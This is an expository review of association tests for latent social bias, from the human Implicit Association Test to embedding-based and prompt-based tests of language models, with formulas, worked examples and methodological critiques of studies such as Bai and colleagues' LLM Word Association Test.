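# Association Tests, Drawing Tasks and Forced Choices as Measures of Latent Associations in AI Models

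## The human tests and the terms of measurement

Association tests measure how closely someone links two ideas, such as women and housework, without asking about the link. Psychologists built them for people who will not report such links or, like small children, cannot. Since 2017 researchers have also given adapted versions to artificial intelligence (AI) models. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, overwhelmingly disagreed that women are bad at managing people. But when the researchers gave it lists of words to do with home and work and asked it to write a woman's or a man's name beside each one, it mostly put the woman's name beside the home words and the man's beside the work words. The average score was 0.76, on a scale where 0 means no lean and 1 means a perfectly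 stereotyped sort. Results for school subjects were similar. In one reply the model wrote "boy" beside physics, astronomy, engineering, maths and geology and "girl" beside literature, music and arts, although it also wrote "girl" beside biology and chemistry.

A latent association is a connection between two concepts that shapes a system's responses without the system stating it. The sorting task that Bai and colleagues named the LLM (large language model) Word Association Test is an indirect measure, because the tester infers the association from performance on another task.

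Much of the literature calls the result "implicit bias", and the word "implicit" has caused much confusion. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) describes two usages. Some psychologists apply the word to the measure, meaning only that it works indirectly, while others apply it to the mental process behind the response, meaning that the process is automatic or unconscious. Greenwald and his colleagues prefer the first usage because researchers can easily agree on whether a test is indirect but have much more trouble agreeing on how automatic a response is. Jan De Houwer and colleagues argued in 2009 that "implicit" is best understood as "automatic".

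"Indirect" is best used to describe how a tester obtains a response, and "implicit" to describe an automatic, undeliberate process. A measure can be indirect without capturing an implicit process, since a person may work out what the task measures and think hard about every answer. Memory researchers made this point around 1990, when they showed that indirect tests do not measure only unconscious processes, nor direct tests only conscious ones. Bai and colleagues use the phrase "implicit bias" throughout their work on AI models, but add that measuring something indirectly implies nothing about the conscious or unconscious state of a model or a mind.

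### The Implicit Association Test

Most of the model tests descend from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task that Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz published in 1998. More than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles have since reported research with it. The test rests on an assumption that Greenwald and Nosek (2001), in *Health of the Implicit Association Test at Age 3*, state plainly: if two concepts are closely associated, people will find sorting easier when both share a response key. Their example is the stereotype that links maths with men. A participant sees words such as "algebra", "poetry" and "lady" one at a time and sorts each into its category by pressing a left or a right key. In the standard version the task has seven blocks:

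| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | male | female |
| 2 | 20 | maths | arts |
| 3 | 20 | male or maths | female or arts |
| 4 | 40 | male or maths | female or arts |
| 5 | 30 | female | male |
| 6 | 20 | female or maths | male or arts |
| 7 | 40 | female or maths | male or arts |

Participants learn the keys in blocks 1, 2 and 5. Blocks 3 and 4 use the congruent pairing, which matches the stereotype, and blocks 6 and 7 use the incongruent pairing, which reverses it. In these four blocks, gender words and subject words strictly alternate. After a mistake, the participant usually has to press the correct key before the next word appears, and the recorded response time includes this correction. People tend to do better on whichever pairing they meet first, so half the participants normally start with the incongruent one, and block 5 is longer than the other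 practice blocks to let the old key habit fade.

The instructions include no questions about participants' opinions. Project Implicit (2025), which runs the best-known public IAT website, explains that participants do not have to agree with a pairing to follow it. Researchers look for interference, meaning slower, longer or less accurate responses when the required pairing is incongruent.

The usual summary of the interference is the D score:

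D = (mean response time, incongruent pairing − mean response time, congruent pairing) ÷ standard deviation of the trials

The standard deviation measures how much one person's response times vary across all trials from both pairings. If someone averages 850 milliseconds (ms) per word under the incongruent pairing and 700 ms under the congruent one, the difference is 150 ms. With a standard deviation of 300 ms, D is 150 divided by 300, or 0.5.

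Dividing by the standard deviation adjusts for overall speed, since people who respond slowly in general, as older people tend to, also show larger raw gaps between any two conditions. Someone who takes 1,700 ms and 1,400 ms, with a standard deviation of 600 ms, has double the raw gap of the person above but the same D. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, chose this formula after comparing scoring methods on large data sets from visitors to a public IAT website. The full version computes one ratio from blocks 3 and 6 and another from blocks 4 and 7, then averages the two. Researchers drop any trial longer than ten seconds. They discard all of a participant's data if more than a tenth of the responses took under 300 ms, because such people are usually hitting keys without reading.

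The way D is calculated limits it to between −2 and 2. If every trial took 700 ms under one pairing and 900 ms under the other, the pooled standard deviation would be 100 ms and D would be 2. For years Project Implicit gave visitors verbal feedback on their scores, with cut-offs at 0.15 for a weak bias, 0.35 for a moderate one and 0.65 for a strong one. Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, note with approval that the site has since changed this feedback.

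The score is also relative. A positive D on the gender and maths test means that the male–maths and female–arts links combined are stronger than the male–arts and female–maths links combined. A person who strongly links men with maths can therefore get the same score as one who strongly links women with the arts.

### Versions for children

Young children cannot read the test's words, and few will sit through 190 trials. *The Development of Implicit Attitudes* (Baron and Banaji, 2006) reports the first child version. Versions for school-age children typically use spoken words and an adapted keyboard. *Measuring implicit attitudes of 4-year-olds* (Cvencek, Greenwald and Meltzoff, 2011) adapts the test further for this age group. Its Preschool IAT has two large buttons, one orange and one green, with matching stripes at the edges of the screen. A recorded voice speaks the good and bad words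 ("happy", "yucky"), and pictures represent the other two categories. Collages and smiling or frowning faces stay in view to remind the child which categories belong on each side. The test has 144 trials, and the child gets praise or a sticker after each task. *The Reliability of Child-Friendly Race-Attitude Implicit Association Tests* (Williams and Steele, 2016) used a short version without words. In five blocks, children aged 5 to 11 sorted photographs of Black and White children and line drawings with a positive or negative meaning, such as happy and sad faces.

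The finding that drew the most attention came from Baron and Banaji, who tested White American six-year-olds, ten-year-olds and adults and found an equally strong implicit preference for White over Black faces in all three groups. In self-reports, the six-year-olds favoured White people, the ten-year-olds did so much less, and the adults reported equal liking. Williams and Steele, who reviewed later work, concluded that the two measures diverge at about age eight or earlier. *Ageist attitudes are already evident in pre‐ and early‐school children* describes a similar gap in attitudes to old age, where a child IAT found a bias among elementary school children whose direct ratings showed none. A natural explanation is that children learn what not to say while the association stays the same. However, Baron and Banaji compared different people at one point in time, so their study cannot show that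 any one child's association stayed the same.

Effects also appear before school age, though less consistently. Cvencek and colleagues first tested flowers and insects, where almost everyone's preference is known. Across 56 four-year-olds, the average score was half a standard deviation above zero, in favour of flowers. Girls took 1,529 ms on average when flowers shared a button with good words and 1,812 ms when insects did. The boys' times were 1,714 and 1,803 ms, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect also reached significance only among children who had the flowers-and-good pairing first. In a second experiment, on attitudes to gender, girls were some 460 ms faster when "girl" and "good" went together, while boys differed by only about 80 ms, in the other direction. So the method works on average at age four, but the results depend a fair amount on the order of the blocks.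 Response times of a second and a half or more also make it harder to call the process automatic.

*Racial Categorization Predicts Implicit Racial Bias in Preschool Children*, a study in Singapore, tested children as young as about three. Older preschoolers were better at sorting faces by race, but the researchers found no link between age and bias once they controlled for that skill. The skill matters because children must be able to tell categories apart before a test can measure what they associate with them. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues similarly warn that if adults sort a category slowly because it is unfamiliar, it will look weakly associated with everything. Cvencek (2025) moved the child test online, where children can take it without an experimenter, and used it to measure the maths and gender stereotype in 72 elementary school pupils.

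Some indirect tests for children don't measure response times. In a drawing task, such as the Draw-a-Scientist Test, a researcher asks the child for a picture and then records features like the sex of the figure. Cvencek lists this test among the implicit measures for this age group. In a picture-choice task, the child points to whichever picture or doll fits a description. The famous doll studies of the 1940s were an early form of this task. It is an example of forced choice, a format in which the respondent must pick one of a fixed set of options.

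### Reliability and validity

The reliability of a blood-pressure monitor is the consistency of its readings, whether from one minute to the next or from one nurse to another. Williams and Steele define reliability more exactly as the proportion of the variation in scores that reflects something consistent rather than random error. If readings in a group of adults have a variance of 225, and random error accounts for 75 of that, reliability is 150 divided by 225, or 0.67. Averaging four readings per person reduces the error variance to about 19 and raises reliability to 0.89. Hypertension researchers repeat their measurements for this reason, and Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues recommend the same to anyone who wants to use the IAT on a single person.

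Psychologists check a test's consistency by comparing the same people's scores on two occasions (test–retest reliability) or by comparing parts of a single session, such as one half of the trials with the other (internal consistency). For tests of models, consistency also involves whether a score stays similar when the instruction is reworded and whether two raters describe a generated picture alike.

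A blood pressure monitor can give consistent readings that misrepresent a patient's ordinary blood pressure, for example if the patient is nervous in every clinic. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute its makers say it measures. Convergent validity is agreement between different tests of the same attribute, as when an arm cuff and a sensor inside an artery rank patients in the same order. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts something outside the test, such as strokes for blood pressure or behaviour for an association test.

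Assessing the IAT's convergent validity takes some judgement, because it is not obvious which other tests should agree with it. In 2001, Greenwald and Nosek took its mostly weak correlations with questionnaires to mean that the IAT often measures something distinct from what people report. In 2003, Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji treated a higher correlation with questionnaires as a mark of better scoring. They used the analogy that height contributes to weight, so measuring height more precisely should raise the correlation between the two, even though it will never be perfect. Under the old scoring method, the correlations ranged from 0.11 for attitudes towards age to 0.69 for the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore. Both arguments can be right, so it is unclear what correlation would count against the test.

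### Terms for models

Researchers look for a model's associations in its internal numbers or its output, rather than in reaction times. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a word, sentence or image. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two lists, treated as arrows, point in the same direction. To compute it, they multiply the lists entry by entry, add the products, and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. For two toy embeddings, (3, 4) and (4, 3), that gives (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it gives 0. The score ranges from −1, for arrows in opposite directions, to 1, for arrows in the same direction. If "scientist" is closer to male words than to female words by this measure, researchers interpret the difference as an association.

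Bommasani and Liang (2022) argue in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* that an association score can't show bias until someone chooses a reference to compare it with. The reference might be equal association with every group, the make-up of the workforce, or the text the model was trained on. A model whose associations exactly match employment statistics is unbiased by the second standard but may well be biased by another. On the word-sorting scale, zero means equal association with every group.

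A prompt is the text a user gives to a model. The model replies one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes probabilities for the next token, and the software usually draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies, so Bai and colleagues averaged their scores over 50 runs.

Developers first train a language model on very large amounts of text, which is called pretraining. They then use alignment training to teach it to follow instructions and avoid harmful or prejudiced output. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model toward the kind they prefer. All eight models that Bai and colleagues tested were aligned, meaning they had gone through alignment training.

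Reasoning models produce text before their final answer, and the units of that text are called reasoning tokens. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares scores on the LLM Word Association Test with and without this step. This is the closest any study has come so far to testing whether a model's associations persist after deliberation. A text-to-image model turns a written description into a picture, which researchers can code much as they would a child's drawing.

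Three disputes about the human tests have carried over to the versions for models. The first is whether scores are reliable enough to reflect a lasting property of the person or model, rather than the occasion and wording of the test. The second is whether the tests measure hidden associations at all. A model may write "Ben" beside "office" only because an instruction to pick one of two names seems to call for the conventional answer. The third is whether scores predict behaviour outside the test. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that findings on this are mixed for both humans and language models.

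## The view that associations are stored in a model's representations

In the earliest versions of the IAT for AI models, researchers calculate which words lie close together in the embeddings a model has already learned. The rationale is that people constantly link groups with roles and places, mostly without meaning to make a point, and a model that learns what words mean from the words around them will learn these links too. Charlesworth (2021) gives the example of innocuous remarks to children, such as "get mommy from the kitchen" and "daddy is still at the office". Because the model receives no prompt and produces no reply, the result cannot depend on how it interprets an instruction or on a trained habit of polite replies.

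The same reasoning lets researchers study past populations that can no longer be tested. *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings* (Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji, 2022) traces stereotypes of 14 social groups between 1800 and 1999, using embeddings from 850 billion words of English-language books.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the method and applied it to GloVe, a ready-made set of word embeddings built from 840 billion tokens of web text. GloVe's software counts which words occur together within a ten-word window and compresses the counts into 300 numbers per word. Two words get similar numbers if they tend to have the same neighbours, even if they rarely appear side by side.

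Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) has two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = mean cosine similarity of w to the words in A − mean cosine similarity of w to the words in B

The effect size compares the two target sets:

d = (mean score of the X words − mean score of the Y words) ÷ standard deviation of the scores of all target words

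Suppose "rose" scores 0.3, "tulip" 0.2, "wasp" −0.1 and "moth" 0.0. The flowers average 0.25 and the insects −0.05, a gap of 0.30. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.18, so d, which can never exceed 2, is about 1.6. A high d means that the two sets of scores hardly overlap. It does not measure how large the similarities are, because d would be the same if all four scores were a hundred times smaller.

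The researchers use a permutation test to check whether a gap could be due to chance. They pool the target words, split them into two equal sets in every possible way, and calculate the p-value, which is the share of splits with a gap at least as large as the real one. Four words allow only six splits. The real split has the largest gap here, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/6, or about 0.17, if the real split is counted. The published formula counts only strictly larger gaps, which would give a p-value of zero, although the accompanying text describes the test as including the observed gap. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 splits, so counting the real one makes little difference.

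Caliskan and colleagues took their words from published psychology studies, which kept them from choosing words that suited their hypothesis. They compared GloVe with eight IAT results:

| Targets | Attributes | People in the IAT study | IAT effect size | GloVe effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
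| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | about 39,000 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths, arts | Male, female | about 28,000 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female | 91 | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental disease, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 135 | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | about 43,000 | 1.42 | 1.21 |

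All eight associations were statistically significant and in the expected direction. The two columns of effect sizes are on different scales, because the IAT figures reflect variation among people and the GloVe figures reflect variation among words. The career row therefore does not show that GloVe is more stereotyped than the public. The paper's first draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), compares the test to measuring the average association of everyone who wrote the text, with no way to see how the writers differ.

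Two further results in the 2017 paper suggest that the geometry reflects more than the habits of IAT participants. In a field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. In GloVe, those names were closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant words. Caliskan and colleagues also scored 50 occupations by how close they were to female rather than male words. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States.

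That correlation makes it less clear whether the associations should be called biases. "Nurse" may lie close to female words because most nurses are women, because people think of nursing as women's work, or both. WEAT cannot distinguish between these explanations, and as Bommasani and Liang argue, whether the result counts as a bias depends on the reference chosen for comparison.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues repeated every test with word2vec, an alternative to GloVe for making word embeddings, trained on Google News. All the effects were again large and significant, and the gender associations of occupations were largely the same in both sets of embeddings, with a correlation of 0.88. The 2017 paper raises the possibility that all implicit human biases are reflected in the statistics of language. It also proposes that psychologists should, by default, check whether learning a language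 is enough to explain how prejudice spreads before they look for a more complex explanation.

Eight successes are a small sample, and the researchers picked well-known IATs that had usable word lists. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) tested how well embeddings predict the size of human IAT effects. WEAT scores correlated with them at 0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variation. The correlation was 0.51 for a version that added people's ratings of how positive or negative words are. The language measures also tracked implicit attitudes more closely than explicit ones, which gives the view some support, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

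### Sentences, contexts and pictures

GloVe gives each word one embedding, so "bank" has the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Newer language models produce contextual embeddings, which change with the surrounding words. To test these models, May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, put each word into bland sentences such as "This is Katie" and "There is love", and applied the WEAT formulas to the embeddings of whole sentences. They called this the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). They ran it on seven systems, including ELMo, GPT and BERT, three language models from 2018, and a simple baseline that averages the GloVe embeddings of the words in a sentence. Asterisks mark effects that stayed significant after a correction for the number of tests:

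| Sentence test | Averaged GloVe | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.56* | 0.42* | 0.81* | 0.62* |
| European and African American names, pleasantness | 0.52* | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.74* | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

May and colleagues warned against concluding that the newer models had kept the harmless association and lost the social ones. Nobody had trained these models to be less biased, and some of the results were odd enough to cast doubt on the measure. The link between maths and men should resemble the link between science and men, since both tests contrast a technical subject with the arts. With averaged GloVe embeddings, both tests gave p-values of 0.00001. BERT's p-values were 0.00001 for maths and 0.14 for science, while GPT's were 0.89 and 0.0001. The researchers concluded that words that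 form a single concept for people may not form one in the model's geometry. They also argued that SEAT can detect a bias but cannot show that a model has none. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) also reports erratic SEAT results when researchers add more context to the sentences.

With SEAT, researchers could test stereotypes that have no good single-word label. May and colleagues used names and adjectives to look for the stereotype of the angry Black woman. They found it in averaged GloVe embeddings and in two older sentence models, but not in GPT or BERT.

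Cosine similarity may be part of the problem. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) reviews evidence that contextual embeddings are anisotropic, meaning that they tend to point in similar directions whatever the words mean. For example, the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0. If both gain a third entry of 10, representing a component that every embedding in the model shares, their similarity rises to 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8, even though the numbers that distinguish the two words have not changed. WEAT subtracts one similarity from another, which removes some of this inflation but leaves only small differences to measure. Some researchers therefore project the embeddings onto a direction that captures the meaning of interest, such as the line from unpleasant to pleasant, and ignore the rest.

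Sentence embeddings may also dilute the effect. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) used the embedding of the relevant word in its sentence instead of an embedding of the whole sentence, and reported that sentence-level tests can underestimate bias. Its results across 92 tests were mixed, though it found racial bias strongly encoded in the models.

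Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, dealt with context by sampling it. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) takes embeddings for each word from random sentences in Reddit comments, 10,000 per word. Each choice of sentences gives one WEAT effect size, and the test combines them into a weighted average:

combined effect size = sum of (weight × effect size) ÷ sum of weights

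*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) explains that each sample's weight is the inverse of a variance, which is the uncertainty within that sample plus the variation between samples. Noisier samples therefore count for less.

Guo and Caliskan found evidence of every bias they tested. Effects were smallest overall in GPT-2 and largest in ELMo, where the race and career associations had been slightly reversed on SEAT. So a model can rank as the most biased or appear free of the usual biases depending on how researchers extract its embeddings. Using thousands of samples also makes statistical significance easier to reach, so a positive CEAT result may reflect a small average effect.

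Bommasani and Liang object to any single score for contextual embeddings, calling it a type error. They point out that BERT's associations will differ depending on whether it processes New York Times articles or posts from a misogynistic forum. On this argument, CEAT measures a model's associations when it processes text from Reddit, which is legitimate but narrower than measuring a fixed set of associations stored in the model.

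In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) replaced the word lists with sets of pictures to create the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT). The test examines how a model represents existing pictures, not pictures it generates. The models had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without human labels, so any association had to come from the pictures. They replicated eight human biases, on subjects from insects and flowers to race and gender. Their results also closely matched three hypotheses from psychology about how race and gender combine.

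Sirotkin (2022) later ran the insect and flower test on embeddings from the first processing stage of 13 vision models. One was a random network that had received no training. It gave an effect size of −0.96, about as large as the trained models' effects at that stage and in the opposite direction to the human effect. An untrained network has learned no associations, so its effect must come from the pictures, perhaps from their colours or backgrounds. A trained model's score is therefore evidence of learned associations only to the extent that it differs from an untrained model's.

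### How well embeddings match human response times

If the geometry of a model resembles people's associations, then distances between words in the model should predict how quickly people sort those words. *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations* (Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this idea. It compares average response times for individual items, taken from the gender–career IAT data of 802,070 people in the UK and the US between 2005 and 2021, with distances between words in 675 variants of 25 language models. The models ranged from simple counts of neighbouring words to versions of Llama and Mistral, two families of LLMs whose embeddings researchers can inspect.

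For each variant, the researchers started with a statistical model that predicted response times from the participants' country and each word's frequency, letters and syllables. Adding the language model's distances significantly improved the prediction in 48% of cases, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The highest correlation was 0.66, from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. A small word2vec model trained on 200 million words of British television subtitles reached 0.60. LLMs held nine of the top ten places by correlation, but word2vec models held nine of the top ten by improvement over the starting model.

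These figures make the support look stronger than it is because they are absolute values, which omit the direction of the relationship. Greater distance went with slower responses in most of the simpler models, as the theory predicts, but consistently with faster responses in the LLMs. GloVe showed the same reversal, even though it supplied the original evidence for the view. The version tested here was trained on a smaller body of text than the one in the 2017 paper. GloVe improved the prediction significantly with only one of three distance measures.

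Porshnev and colleagues ruled out alignment training as the main reason for the reversal because GloVe has had none. They then looked at the test items, which mix personal names such as "Rebecca" with common nouns such as "business". People responded faster to names, and the LLMs' distances separated names from nouns sharply. In one version of Llama 2 7B, the correlation between distance and type of word was 0.82. This could explain why the LLMs correlate so strongly with response times, but it does not obviously explain the reversal. The names also had the smaller distances, and small distances with fast responses should produce the expected sign.

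It also changes what the 0.66 means, because a language model can predict which items people sort quickly just by separating names from nouns, without linking men to careers. The study is good evidence that embeddings contain information relevant to the IAT, but weaker evidence that they contain the stereotype. *Testing for the Role of Linguistic Distributional Knowledge* (Porshnev, Wingfield and colleagues, 2026) followed it with an analysis of 4.7 million single responses from 42,849 people. Language models again captured patterns in the data, and the simpler ones generally did better than the LLMs.

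### What else the distances might measure

Like the IAT, WEAT gives a relative score, so it has the same problem. *ML-EAT* (2024) re-examined the age test in the table above, where GloVe's effect size was 1.21. It found that both young and old people's names were closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, with the young people's names closer still. A reader who saw only the effect size would probably conclude that old people's names were close to the unpleasant words. Reporting the separate similarities alongside the effect size would solve this problem with almost no extra work.

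The choice of words is a harder problem. Caliskan and colleagues borrowed their lists, which makes cherry-picking less of a concern, but a short borrowed list can still be unrepresentative. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reran some of the tests with much longer lists from LIWC, a dictionary that groups words by topic and emotion. European American names were still more strongly associated with pleasantness than African American names. Male and female names, which the original study had not tested for pleasantness, showed no clear difference. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) reduced the researcher's role further by using an algorithm to generate tests from the embeddings and a list of names. Crowdworkers judged the associations it found to be largely consistent with human stereotypes. So the broad racial and gender findings do not depend on a few hand-picked words.

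Individual scores can depend on the particular words chosen. Porshnev and colleagues describe work by Zhang and others in which a word and its plural had opposite gender biases. Porshnev and colleagues also found that GloVe places "business" slightly nearer to "family" than to "career", and suggest that the common phrase "family business" is responsible. Averaging over eight words per category, as in the gender–career test, gives only limited protection against these effects.

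Word frequency causes a related difficulty, because a rare word's embedding rests on few examples and its position may partly reflect the word's rarity. Caliskan and colleagues dropped the African American names from the original IAT that were too rare in GloVe's text, along with an equal number of European American names, and kept 32 of 50 in each group. This removed the worst cases but did not match the remaining names for frequency. Porshnev and colleagues controlled for frequency when predicting response times, but the standard WEAT formula does not.

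Some researchers also doubt the formula itself. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Bommasani and Liang compared several embedding measures with trends in US employment and found that some earlier measures correlated negatively or not at all, while their own correlated strongly. The high correlation with occupations in the 2017 paper therefore should not be assumed for embedding tests in general.

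A different objection accepts that the associations are real but questions whether they are hidden. People write openly prejudiced things as well as unthinking ones, and a word embedding mixes the two. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) therefore argues that WEAT measures a joint effect of explicit and implicit bias. Caliskan and colleagues thought the match between embeddings and the IAT added credence to the IAT. But if counts of neighbouring words are enough to produce IAT-like results, the IAT may partly reflect the language people have heard rather than their own attitudes. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* describes growing support for the idea that implicit bias can arise in this way.

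The most recent challenge concerns probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to read a concept from a model's internal numbers. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) shows why a probe's score does not necessarily measure occupation, even if the probe can tell biographies of surgeons from biographies of nurses almost perfectly. For example, one probe might give a restaurant review 1 point for good service and 0 for bad, while a second also adds half a point for good food. The second probe scores reviews of good service 1 or 1.5 and reviews of bad service 0 or 0.5. Both probes rank every good-service review above every bad-service one, so both are perfectly accurate, but the second partly measures food.

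Klein found the same thing in practice with two open LLMs, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For the occupation test, men made up 90% of the surgeons and women 90% of the nurses in the sample used to train the probes, close to the proportions in the full set of biographies. An LLM then rewrote other biographies, changing only the person's pronouns, first name and other gendered words. Among Qwen probes with statistically equivalent accuracy, this edit moved the occupation score by 9% to 42% of the distance between a typical nurse's score and a typical surgeon's. When Klein trained the probes on samples in which gender and occupation were unrelated, the average shift mostly disappeared.

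Klein's claim is narrower than "probes are invalid". Researchers should name the attributes most likely to contaminate a score and check whether the score changes when only those attributes change. The finding does not apply directly to WEAT, which uses no trained probe, but WEAT's word lists can cause similar confusion. Lists of Black and White names may also differ in frequency, or in the age and class of the people who have them, and researchers cannot tell from a high effect size which difference produced it. A fair check would compare names that match on everything except race. The evidence from the longer and automatically generated lists makes it unlikely that such confusion explains all the results, but it could well explain part of any one score.

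Even a clean score would not show whether the model uses the association. Bommasani and Liang found that GPT-2's representations amplified the biases in its training data, but this amplification did not appear in text sampled from the model. Supporters of embedding tests can argue that only looking inside the model could reveal it. But a latent association has to shape a system's responses, and distances between embeddings cannot establish that on their own.

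## The view that indirect prompts reveal what direct questions hide

Researchers cannot run embedding tests on most commercial models because the companies keep the embeddings private, so Bai and colleagues study the models' replies instead. They note that Americans now express strong support for integrated schools and equal opportunities at work, yet still treat groups differently when deciding whom to help, hire, date or sit beside. Bai and colleagues suspect that alignment training affects language models in roughly the way social pressure affects people. It suppresses blatantly racist or sexist statements but may leave in place the associations a model picked up in pretraining. If they are right, a model can pass every direct test of bias and still have those associations.

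### The direct tests GPT-4 passed

The team first gave GPT-4 three existing tests, and the detailed scores are in an early version of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024). One of them, BBQ, is a question-answering benchmark that includes questions nobody could answer from the text provided, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, did not work hard enough to keep their job. On 98% of these questions, GPT-4 correctly replied that it did not have enough information. The lowest rate for any topic was 94%, for age.

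BOLD gives a model the opening of a text and scores how positive the continuation is. GPT-4 averaged 0.24 for African Americans and 0.25 for European Americans, a difference that is tiny compared with the variation within each group. The third test consists of 70 hypothetical yes-or-no decisions, each about one person. GPT-4 answered yes in 91% of cases for Black people and 89% for White people. On a fourth benchmark, run by another team, GPT-4 mostly refused to agree with stereotyped statements.

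Only the fourth benchmark asks for something like an opinion. The 70 decisions already test behaviour, and GPT-4 passed those too, so an indirect test has to do more than switch from opinions to behaviour. Bai and colleagues think it also needs to involve comparison. They cite psychological research in which people's implicit biases were clearer when they chose between two candidates than when they judged each one separately.

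### The two indirect tests

In the LLM Word Association Test, a model sorts a shuffled list of words between two labels. Bai and colleagues took the material from 21 human IATs: nine on race, four on gender, three on religion and five they group under health, including age and body weight. They replaced photographs of Black and White faces with the words "black" and "white".

Each test had four versions: the main wording, two rewordings of the instruction, and one with synonyms of the original words. Each version was run 50 times on each of eight aligned models, for a total of 33,600 prompts. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, and four open models from the Llama family.

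The LLM Relative Decision Test measures the same associations through small decisions. In one example, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple who will run two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, and then suggests who should lead which. In another, a Black and a White preschooler enter a drawing competition, and the model suggests which child should draw "painful" and which "joyful". No single answer is clearly objectionable, so the evidence is the pattern over many runs. The score is the share of decisions that go against the marginalised group, and a score of 0.5 means the decisions favour neither group.

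### How the word score works

The published formula for the word test is:

score = (Julia's wedding words ÷ all words given to Julia) + (Ben's office words ÷ all words given to Ben) − 1

A perfectly stereotyped sort of seven wedding words and seven office words scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Bai and colleagues also give a milder example, in which Julia gets three of the wedding words and Ben gets six of the office words. They report its score as 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29.

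Their formula gives a different answer from the worked example because it divides by the number of words each name received, whereas the example divides by the length of each list. Julia received three wedding words and the one office word that Ben did not get, so she has four words. Ben received six office words and the other four wedding words, so he has ten. The score should therefore be 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35.

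The two versions agree when each name gets half the words. Otherwise the formula gives the more extreme score, by a factor that depends only on f, the share of all words that went to Julia:

formula score = list score ÷ 4f(1 − f)

In the example, f is 4/14, so the divisor is about 0.82, and 0.29 becomes 0.35. The gap between the two scores grows quickly as the split becomes more uneven. Suppose a model writes "Ben" beside every word except "wedding". Dividing by list length gives 1/7 + 7/7 − 1 = 0.14, a weak association. The formula gives 1/1 + 7/13 − 1 = 0.54, which looks like a strong stereotype even though only one word was treated differently.

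If Ben gets all 14 words, the formula divides zero by zero. The software may have avoided this by adding 0.01 to each denominator, which would explain why a perfect sort appears as 0.997 or 0.998 in the early version's tables. If so, a reply with "Ben" beside every word would score about −0.5, a strong reverse stereotype, even though it treats wedding and office words alike.

Researchers who later extended the test to more models, other languages and transgender people all used the printed formula. Anyone comparing scores across these studies would need to know how evenly each model divided the words, which an average score does not show.

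### What the tests found

The early version gives these averages over the eight models for the main wording:

| Test | Word score (0 = no lean) | Decision score (0.5 = no lean) |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", pleasantness | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| "Black" and "white", guilt | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Skin tone | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| "Black" and "white", weapons | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Black names | −0.03 | 0.72 |
| Hispanic names | −0.02 | 0.74 |
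| Asian names | −0.03 | 0.78 |
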